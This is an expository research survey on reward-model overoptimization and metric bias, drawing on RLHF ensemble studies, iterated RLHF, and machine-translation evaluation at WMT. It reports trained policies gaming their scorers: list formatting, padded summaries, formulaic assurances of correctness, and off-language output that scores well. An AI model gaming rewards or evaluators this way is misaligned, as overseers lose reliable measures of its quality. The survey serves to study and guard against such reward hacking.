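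In mathematics and programming, researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This is the success rate a perfect selector would reach. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found a smaller loss, from 68.3% to 66.8% at 256 attempts. A hybrid that used only some of the trained model's word choices reached 72.5% and kept most of the single-attempt gain. So improving single attempts doesn't have to reduce variety. Nakano and colleagues had proposed adapting the training objective to later selection, an idea that *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) takes up.

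### When the trained model scores its own answers

When no exact check is available at deployment, one substitute that takes little compute is to ask the trained model whether each of its solutions is correct. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two small models on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

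For models not trained in verification, best-of-n with these scores did much worse than either a majority vote among final answers or a vote that weighted each solution by its score. Best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score, so one wrong solution with a very high score can spoil the choice, whereas in a vote many other solutions can outweigh it.

Sareen and colleagues then trained the same model to solve problems and to judge its own solutions, using the correctness labels that reinforcement learning produces anyway. With the least weight on judging, the model judged about 50% of solutions correctly on an equal mix of correct and incorrect ones, no better than chance. More weight raised its judging accuracy to about 80%. With the training algorithm GRPO, this improvement came with a drop in single-attempt accuracy at solving problems, from about 54% to 35%. With another algorithm,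 Leave-One-Out PPO, single-attempt accuracy was highest at an intermediate weight.

After this training, weighted voting was the best method for the model that writes short solutions, with eight or more samples. The paper is inconsistent about the model that reasons at length. The main text also favours weighted voting for that model, but the appendix describes best-of-n as the best use of computation.

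The new verifier also worked on outputs it had not learned from. Sareen and colleagues used it to weight votes among solutions from the original model. In one attempt, the original model solved 34.1% of problems and the trained model solved 58.6%. With many samples, the original model came close to the trained one.

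## Google's twenty-five reward models disagreed about optimized outputs

Nakano and colleagues trusted their validation reward model only for selected answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a similar check throughout reinforcement learning. The Anthropic team split its human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and the other only to measure the result. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

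Bai and colleagues warned that this experiment could miss failures common to both models. They also had people chat with versions of a policy from different points in training, and the policy's reward model had predicted much higher ratings than people gave. A good part of the gap arose because these conversations differed from the prompts used for the predictions, so exploitation of the scorer wasn't the only cause.

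The two reward models in the split also had a common origin. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already been through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of text. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google argued that reward models with the same pretraining data are too alike, so the gap between them may understate the problem.

### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

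To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, in this case the model's starting parameters and the sample of web text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

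In the TL;DR task, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In another, it writes a helpful assistant's next reply. The reward models for both tasks learned from pairs of responses that people had ranked, and the pairs for the assistant task came from Bai and colleagues' data. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy has to summarize news articles without contradicting them. Its reward models learned from individually labelled examples to judge whether one text supports another.

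The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The table gives their average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across models.

| Size | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| Large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |
| XXL (one model, evaluation only) | 79.5 | 71.5 | 92.9 |

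A developer with only this test would have little reason to prefer one of the 25 to another.

### Three readings of the same winner

Eisenstein and colleagues had each XL reward model pick the best of 64 summaries. They scored the winner with the model that picked it, with the four other models from the same pretraining run, and with the twenty models from other runs. They then averaged each of these three kinds of score over all twenty-five picking models.

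| XL models that score the winner | Summaries: one sample | Summaries: best of 64 | Replies: one sample | Replies: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 0.59 | 2.29 |
| Same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
| Other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 | 0.59 | 1.96 |

For summaries, the selecting model's score rose by 2.21. Scores from models from the same pretraining run rose by 89% as much, and scores from models from other runs rose by 76% as much. Across both tasks and all three sizes, these percentages ranged from 89 to 94% within a pretraining run and from 74 to 81% between runs.

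Transfer hardly depended on the number of samples. Between runs, it was 76% for both the best of two summaries and the best of 64, and it never fell by more than four percentage points in the other cases. The worked example's normal model also predicts a constant transfer, equal to sin(π(p − ½)) for two scorers with equal spread that agree on a fraction p of random pairs. The XL models from different runs agreed on 78% of pairs of summaries, so the predicted transfer is 77%.

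In best-of-n, the other reward models' scores kept rising, whereas the paper's abstract describes overoptimization more starkly, saying that aligning outputs to one reward model does not improve another's score. But the other models' scores don't measure true quality either. In the worked example, transfer was 75%, but only half of the selecting scorer's gain was true quality.

The models disagreed more about which output was best. With 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 39 to 45% of the time, compared with 55 to 70% for models from the same run and 6% by chance. Larger models didn't agree more often. When picking the best of 64 summaries, models from the same run agreed 59% of the time at base size and 43% at XL.

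These differences came from random seeds alone. If a company builds its training scorer and its selection scorer from the same pretrained model, the two will probably agree partly because they share that model, so a high score from the selection scorer is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked how well the reward models agreed about Reddit summaries during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, the policy wrote five summaries of each test post, and the reward models ranked them. The researchers compared the models in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Average correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those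 from the same run.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the preference data don't determine how the reward models behave on such outputs. Part of the fall in rank correlation could also arise because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike. Five summaries of nearly equal quality are hard to rank consistently, even for scorers that have not become worse. Rank correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a selection scorer's choice among the trained policy's outputs depends more on the scorer's own errors.

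### What ensembles gain

If scorers make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores in four ways: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement. The median and minimum make sense only if all the models' scores share the same zero point, but Bradley–Terry training leaves that zero point arbitrary for each prompt. The researchers therefore added a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

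A fine-tuning ensemble has five reward models from one pretraining run, while a pretraining ensemble has one from each of five runs. Each scorer picked the best of 64 summaries, and the single XXL model judged whether that summary beat an unselected one. It did 85.3% of the time when a single XL model made the pick, 87.3% with the mean score of a fine-tuning ensemble, and 90.0% with that of a pretraining ensemble. Changing how the ensemble combined its scores made little difference.

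Model size mattered more. A pretraining ensemble of five base models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, reached 72.1%, while a single large model with 770 million parameters reached 79.2%.

Pretraining ensembles had the clearest advantage in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. The next table gives the XXL model's average score for assistant policies trained with base-size reward models.

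| KL penalty β | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three did about equally well. As the penalty weakened, the pretraining ensemble reached the highest peak and then declined the least, but it still overoptimized.

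The XXL evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data, to act as a second evaluator. Its ratings broadly confirmed the advantage of ensembles but showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the XXL evaluator's had. The XXL evaluator had therefore missed some of the overoptimization, as Bai and colleagues feared their measuring model might.

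### Why averaging has a limit

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple formula for what averaging can achieve. If J scorers have a shared error S and independent private errors E of equal variance, the error of their mean has variance

Var(S) + Var(E)/J.

In the worked example, both variances are 0.5. Using one scorer to choose the best of sixteen patches raises true quality by 1.25. Using the mean of five scorers raises it by 1.40, and averaging more scorers could raise it by at most 1.44. A perfect scorer would raise it by 1.77.

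Penalizing disagreement doesn't remove this limit. The average variance among the five scores for a patch is 0.4 no matter how large the shared error is, because a shared error moves all five together. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If all the scorers overrate some patches by the same amount, they give the same scores that accurate scorers would give to better patches. Only outside information, such as an exact check, can distinguish the two cases.

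*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a compatible result for training. Ensembles of unbiased reward models have a guarantee against reward hacking, but models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors that prevent full recovery of the true reward.

Adding variety can also hurt if the members are poor scorers. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes a system that learns to write grading criteria for images and text, with other models scoring those criteria. Its results got worse whenever training combined several of these scorers. The scorers often disagreed, and their average score was close to random noise.

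### Faults that the ensembles rewarded too

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors by comparing the trained policies' outputs with the original preference data. Every policy in this comparison was trained with either a single large reward model or a pretraining ensemble of large reward models.

About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the preference data were formatted as lists, so a simple count gives no sign that people favoured lists. After training with three of the five single reward models, or with the ensemble, roughly 50% of replies were lists.

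Reddit summaries became twice as long under the ensemble, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled. In this task, the preference data already leaned slightly in that direction, and training amplified the tendency. News summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is unlikely to contradict its source. Ensembles did little better than single models on news, and the type of ensemble hardly mattered.

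In Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation of these failures, ensemble members tend to disagree about outputs near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but far from those data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their agreement then looks like confidence. A selection scorer that made the same error would pick the longest of the trained policy's summaries.

### Why another study was more optimistic

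Coste, Anwar and colleagues concluded in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization for best-of-n. They followed Gao and colleagues' method, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five reward models. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels.

With up to 12,500 samples, the gold score never declined when the ensemble used either its members' lowest score or their mean score minus a multiple of the variance. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles finished about 30% above the average single model with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalized methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty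 of 0.01 to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered its final performance.

The better result can't be due to more varied members, because all five came from the same pretrained model. The source of the labels is a more likely reason. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's faults couldn't show up in the results. Some labels were reversed, but at random, so the reversals had no consistent tendency like the slight preference for longer summaries in the Reddit data.

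The training procedure differed too. Coste and colleagues recorded scores during each run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty. They argue that a policy in the middle of a run may not yet be the best its reward model could produce at that distance, so it puts less pressure on the scorer. They also checked the outputs for specific faults, which an average score can hide.

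Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The teams also didn't have people judge the ensembles' choices, though researchers in machine translation have done so.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Combining reward models in an ensemble doesn't train any of them on the trained policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues did this by collecting comparisons of new policies' outputs and retraining the reward model roughly every week. In a controlled test, they kept the number of comparisons at about 44,000 but replaced two thirds of them with comparisons of outputs from best-of-n and from newer policies. People clearly preferred the resulting policy. The newer comparisons were also harder for the final reward model, which matched people's choices on 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from the newer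 policies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds with small models and the gold reward model that Coste and colleagues used. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers, the gold model labelled them, and a new reward model trained the next policy. The gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization always remained.

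Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. By the fourth round, ensembles of models with 160 million parameters did almost as well as the reward model trained on all the comparisons.

The most reliable method started each new policy from the original model. When training continued from the previous policy instead, a policy that had overoptimized an early reward model did not recover under later, better ones. A company that repairs its training scorer may therefore have to retrain the policy from an earlier version.

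### Evidence from newer models

Pretraining still affects reward models built from recent language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same preference data and settings. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The pretrained models' own word probabilities differed in the same way.

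With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training and then leveled off. It took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it, and even then, reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they show that training on the same preference data may not erase differences between base models.

Scores still diverge during training when the scorer is a language-model judge, and these judges often disagree with one another. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before grading scored a policy of the same size during training. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by this judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by a separate gold evaluator fell from 803 to 502. Only the directions of change can be compared, because the ratings are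 on different scales. The result shows that the scorers increasingly disagreed, but not necessarily that people would notice a decline.

Mathematics problems with known answers avoid that uncertainty. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without showing it the answers. An evaluator model read each solution, and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the true answers. In much longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

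Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. These models differ from one another far more than Google's five pretraining runs did. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving a single evaluator the true answers to some of the training problems worked better. With answers to 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly in the long runs, and with 10% it remained stable.

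## Machine translations picked by one metric and graded by others

Machine translation offers unusually good evidence on whether one scorer can confirm another's choices. Researchers have built many scorers, which they call metrics, and regularly compare them with human judgements. Trained raters also provide an outside evaluation, following clear rules to mark each error in a translation and grade how serious it is.

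String-matching metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. Neural metrics such as COMET and MetricX are language models trained on human ratings. Some also need a reference, while others, called quality-estimation (QE) metrics, need only the source text and its translation. A text that a user has just submitted has no reference, so only QE metrics can score its translations directly.

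### Two ways to pick a translation

QE reranking is best-of-n with a QE metric as the selection scorer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects with a reference-based metric. It scores each candidate against the other samples, treating them as if they were human translations, and returns the candidate with the best average score.

For example, the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um halb acht" means that the train leaves at 7:30. A translator who reads "halb acht" as "half past eight" gets the time wrong by an hour. Suppose a system draws three candidates, with these invented scores:

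| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train leaves at half past eight. | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| B: The train departs at half past eight. | 0.9 | – | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C: The train leaves at 7:30. | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.55 | 0.80 |

MBR picks A, which is wrong but the most similar to the other two. The QE metric takes the German into account and picks C. MBR works well when mistakes are isolated, because each one makes its translation unlike the rest. Like a vote among final answers, it fails when most samples contain the same mistake.

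MBR also costs more. With 128 samples, QE reranking needs 128 scores for each text and full MBR needs about 16,000.

### Gains that spread to related metrics

Researchers knew that selecting translations with a metric inflates that metric's score, and some assumed that a different metric would give a fair evaluation. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that assumption at Google in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations of each text segment from Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each metric to pick one. Then they scored every pick with every metric, using human reference translations where a metric needed them. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable word fragment at every step.

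The table gives some of their averages over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the rest.

| Selection | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
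| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Every metric gave its best score to the translations it had picked. This is guaranteed for QE metrics, which apply the same calculation both times. It isn't guaranteed for the other metrics, because they compared candidates with samples when selecting but with human references when evaluating.

The gains also varied by metric. XCOMET-XXL scores rose by 7.6 points when translations were picked with XCOMET-XXL itself. The rise was 57% as large when they were picked with CometKiwi23-XXL, which is from the same family of metrics, 42% as large with MetricX, and only 4% as large with chrF. Picking with MetricX slightly lowered COMET22 scores, even though both are neural metrics.

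A developer who selected translations with MetricX would have seen a clear improvement when checking them with XCOMET-XXL, but a steep decline with chrF. The grid can't show which result was right. A translation can share fewer character sequences with the reference because it is worse, or because it uses different but equally good words.

### What human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues therefore had people mark the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater judged every translation of a given segment, so no method was scored lower because its rater was stricter. Error scores ran from 0 to 25, and lower scores were better.

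Picking with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In some cases raters found the picks significantly worse, including MetricX's for Chinese–English and its QE version's for English–Malayalam. Overall, raters judged the QE version's picks worse than greedy translations, yet six neural metrics (MetricX, two versions of XCOMET and three of CometKiwi) scored them higher. The metrics' agreement was weak evidence that the picks were better because the metrics shared errors, as in the worked example with two scorers.

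The picks tended to read well but contain mistranslations. On Chinese user reviews, picking with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. One Chinese sentence says a seller had not shipped an item yet but could do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both picked a translation that said the item was out of stock. Reference-based MetricX doesn't use the source text, so in MBR it can give a high score to a fluent but made-up detail that appears in many samples, like the wrong departure time in the train example.

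An ensemble of metrics did better. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system returned the one with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble combined neural and string-matching metrics whose licences allow commercial use. It had the lowest error score overall and in five of the six language pairs, and its improvement over greedy decoding was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

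Kovacs and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' different biases. In the shipping example, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 gave the out-of-stock translation low scores, which kept it from being chosen. Combining closely related metrics did not help in the same way. When MetricX's QE version chose 32 candidates and MetricX picked among them, the resulting translations had more errors than those from greedy decoding in all three kinds of Chinese text that the study reports separately. Those subsets are small, but the pattern fits the finding from Google's reward models that ensembles improve more when their members are less similar.

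In the worked example, even a noisy scorer improved quality compared with an average sample. Here the comparison is with greedy translations, which are usually better than average samples, so a picked translation has to make up that difference first. The result shows that a single metric was a poor replacement for greedy decoding, but it doesn't show that the metric's choices were no better than chance, because the raters didn't judge any random samples. Each translation also had only one rater, which makes small differences uncertain.

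### Why earlier human studies found gains

Earlier studies, some co-written by Freitag, had found that people preferred translations picked by a single metric to greedy translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that translation systems have since become too good for single-metric selection to help. Human references scored better than the systems' translations in those studies, but in 2024 Gemini's greedy translations scored better than the references in all six language pairs. If selection used to help mainly by removing clumsy wording, there is little for it to remove from a fluent model's translations, and the mistranslations it adds outweigh the benefit.

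They also considered, as another explanation, whether the metrics had failed on kinds of text missing from their training data, such as speech transcripts and social-media posts, but the ratings showed no clear pattern. In German, MetricX's picks had far more errors than greedy translations on news, a familiar kind of text (3.47 against 1.95), and slightly fewer on social-media posts (1.17 against 1.29).

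Another possibility was that they had chosen the wrong metrics for the human study. They checked how well the remaining metrics agreed with the error scores, and only XCOMET-XL looked clearly better. Its rank correlation with human scores, when it used samples as references, ranged from 0.09 for English–Hindi to 0.34 for Chinese–English. Ignoring ties, that means it ordered two translations as the raters did about 55% to 67% of the time. Most of the translations in this check had already been through selection, so they may have been harder to tell apart than ordinary samples.

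A later experiment gives the explanation some support. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used an older QE metric, CometKiwi22, to pick translations from up to 1,024 samples. They evaluated the picks with several other metrics, and four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each size of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Higher ratings are better.

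| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Here, picking with a single metric clearly helped, though it helped the three larger models much less than the two smaller ones, as one would expect if better models leave less to improve. But Tan and colleagues compared their picks with a single random sample, which is an easier baseline than greedy decoding, so their results don't contradict the Google study or show that the picks would have beaten greedy translations from the same models.

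String-matching metrics understated these gains. Raters scored the translations picked from the 14-billion-parameter model's samples slightly above single samples from the 72-billion-parameter model, but BLEU and chrF++ never scored a smaller model above a larger one.

For English–Icelandic, BLEU and chrF++ were better indicators of failure than the neural metrics that Tan and colleagues used for evaluation. All the models except the largest often switched to Chinese, and CometKiwi22 gave such output high scores. In one example, a single sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30, while the pick from 1,024 samples was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. As the number of samples grew, the neural evaluation metrics rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply. The failure was clear without human raters because the output was in the wrong language. Drawing more samples made it worse,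 as with the rare bad patches in the worked example.

### Training on a metric instead of selecting with it

Tan and colleagues also compared selection with reinforcement learning. They reproduced a published method that trains Qwen2.5 models with CometKiwi-XL, a larger relative of their selection metric, as the reward. One version added BLEU to the reward. The table shows English–Chinese results. MetricX scores are negated so that higher is better in every column.

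| System | BLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, one sample | 30.4 | −3.50 | 70.9 |
| 3 billion, best of 8 | 31.7 | −2.84 | 74.7 |
| 3 billion, trained on CometKiwi-XL | 22.9 | −3.97 | 69.8 |
| 3 billion, trained on CometKiwi-XL and BLEU | 34.3 | −3.50 | 72.0 |
| 7 billion, one sample | 35.2 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7 billion, best of 8 | 35.8 | −2.52 | 77.0 |
| 7 billion, trained on CometKiwi-XL | 27.8 | −2.43 | 78.0 |

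Training the 7-billion-parameter model raised both neural metrics slightly more than selection did, but it lowered BLEU by 7.4 points, while selection left BLEU almost unchanged. The smaller model scored worse on all three metrics after training on CometKiwi-XL alone, and adding BLEU to the reward prevented this.

These figures suggest that training moved the translations further than selection did toward what the neural metrics score highly. They don't show how much translation quality fell, because nobody rated the trained models' output. Tan and colleagues trained these models themselves because the method's developers had not released theirs, so the smaller model's poor result may partly reflect that particular training run.

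A metric can also influence a model when it is used to select the training data. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for any case in which the evaluation metric, or a related one, also influenced the output. To study the effect of training data, they trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or for the highest scores from CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX.

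Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data that metric had selected. On English–Chinese, for example, the CometKiwi score was 67.8 with random data, 73.0 with data selected by CometKiwi, 72.1 with MetricX's selection and 68.5 with XCOMET's. Filtered data also beat random data on most metrics. With CometKiwi's selection, scores rose on all nine metrics in the comparison, including BLEU and chrF. The improvement over random data was therefore probably real, but the metrics couldn't establish which filter was best.

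Metrics disagreed more when one of them was used to select the outputs. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 Chinese translations of each English segment from Tower-v2, Unbabel's translation model, and picked among them with MBR. When they used COMET to pick, the COMET score rose by 1.2 points. Between ordinary systems, a difference that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and the neural metric BLEURT fell slightly. Language-model judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 was used to pick Chinese–English translations, its average grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while both COMET and chrF declined.

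### A minority of translations caused most of the disagreement

System averages don't show where the disagreement comes from, so Pombal and colleagues also compared individual translations. They first replaced greedy translations from a 7-billion-parameter Tower model with greedy ones from a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement made without using a metric as a guide. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments.

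They then kept the smaller model and used COMET to pick its translations. COMET and chrF still agreed for about 63% of segments, but for roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Picking with BLEURT instead also inflated COMET scores, though by less. BLEURT and COMET are closely correlated, so COMET would be a biased check on translations picked with BLEURT.

The same distortion appeared when they compared COMET with human scores. The data came from the 2024 evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Unbabel had entered a 70-billion-parameter Tower model and used MBR with COMET to pick its translations. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that this system came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human raters put it in the winning group for eight pairs, the most of any entrant,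 but they put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organizers had added for comparison, in that group for nine.

The organizers thought this was probably because they had ranked systems with the same metric Unbabel used to select its translations. Pombal and colleagues, several of whom work at Unbabel, list the ranking metrics as MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL. If that list is right, the organizers used a relative of COMET rather than COMET itself, and the case would be a stronger warning against using related metrics as checks.

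### Correcting an affected metric

Pombal and colleagues measured the harm from interference by how well metrics ranked Unbabel's system against the others. For each pair of systems, they used a p-value to express how strongly the human scores favoured one system, and another p-value to do the same for a metric's scores. The pair's score was one minus the difference between the two p-values. If the p-values were 0.05 for the human scores and 0.65 for the metric's, the pair's score would be 0.4.

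COMET averaged 0.828 over all pairs that included Unbabel's system. MetricX averaged 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820, so replacing COMET with another single neural metric would not have helped. Against strong systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, COMET averaged only 0.678, and the other two did slightly worse. Strong systems are also harder to rank, so interference can't explain the whole drop.

The MINTADJUST correction estimates the score COMET would have given a translation without interference. It first measures how COMET's scores usually relate to other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric selected. For a translation that COMET picked, it then ignores COMET's score and predicts one from the other metrics' scores. If those scores usually go with a COMET score of 85, the translation gets about 85 even if COMET gave it 88. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics'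 scores may be inflated too.

In the main test, the correction barely changed the average over all pairs, which was 0.8278 against 0.8277 for unadjusted COMET. Against strong systems it raised the average from 0.678 to 0.685, and it was more consistent across languages. The best version used only reference-based metrics and learned from every other system's translations. It reached 0.866 over all pairs, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing several versions on the same test data. A simple average of the same reference-based metrics, scaled segment by segment, reached 0.846, so much of the improvement came from the choice of metrics.

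### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

For the next WMT evaluation, the organizers combined five metrics in their automatic ranking. Three were the neural metrics CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL and a version of MetricX. The other two were scores from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were given the same grading prompt. The organizers hoped these language-model judges would reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their outputs. But Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the neural metrics' scores often correlate strongly with one another, and that some entrants had used the language-model judge as a reward model.

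The scores for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic show why a mixture of metrics may not be enough. Higher scores in this table are better.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored well above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three neural metrics, but both judges rated Gemini higher. With equal weights, the neural metrics determined the result, and Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first, several places above Gemini.

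Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics for all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the raters and won 14 language pairs. The organizers took the gap between the automatic and human rankings as evidence that automatic scores are biased. Tuning a system on the metrics would produce such a gap, but the gap alone doesn't prove that tuning caused it. The automatic scores exaggerated Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality but weren't baseless, since it was still the best of the entries limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters.

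The organizers couldn't afford to have people judge every entry, so they chose about 18 systems for each language pair, mostly by automatic rank. A system tuned on the metrics could therefore take a place from a better one. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in 2026, regardless of its automatic scores.

At least one 2026 entrant also changed its selection method. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates with one another in a round-robin vote instead of scoring each one separately. The paper reports that this method correlates much better with human judgements than standard methods do.

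### Images picked and graded by the same reward

Image generators have the same problem. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) describe a method that quickly makes many rough drafts of an image, picks the best and finishes only that one. They tried several scorers for picking the draft and used several metrics to measure the improvement over generating a single image.

Gains were largest when the same scorer picked and graded the images. Scores rose 270% for ImageReward, a model of human preferences, compared with 40% for HPSv3, another preference model, and 26% for VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The 270% partly reflects ImageReward's low starting score. But its scores also levelled off with only a few candidates to choose from, and Rawal and colleagues suspect that it was rewarding a narrow visual preference.

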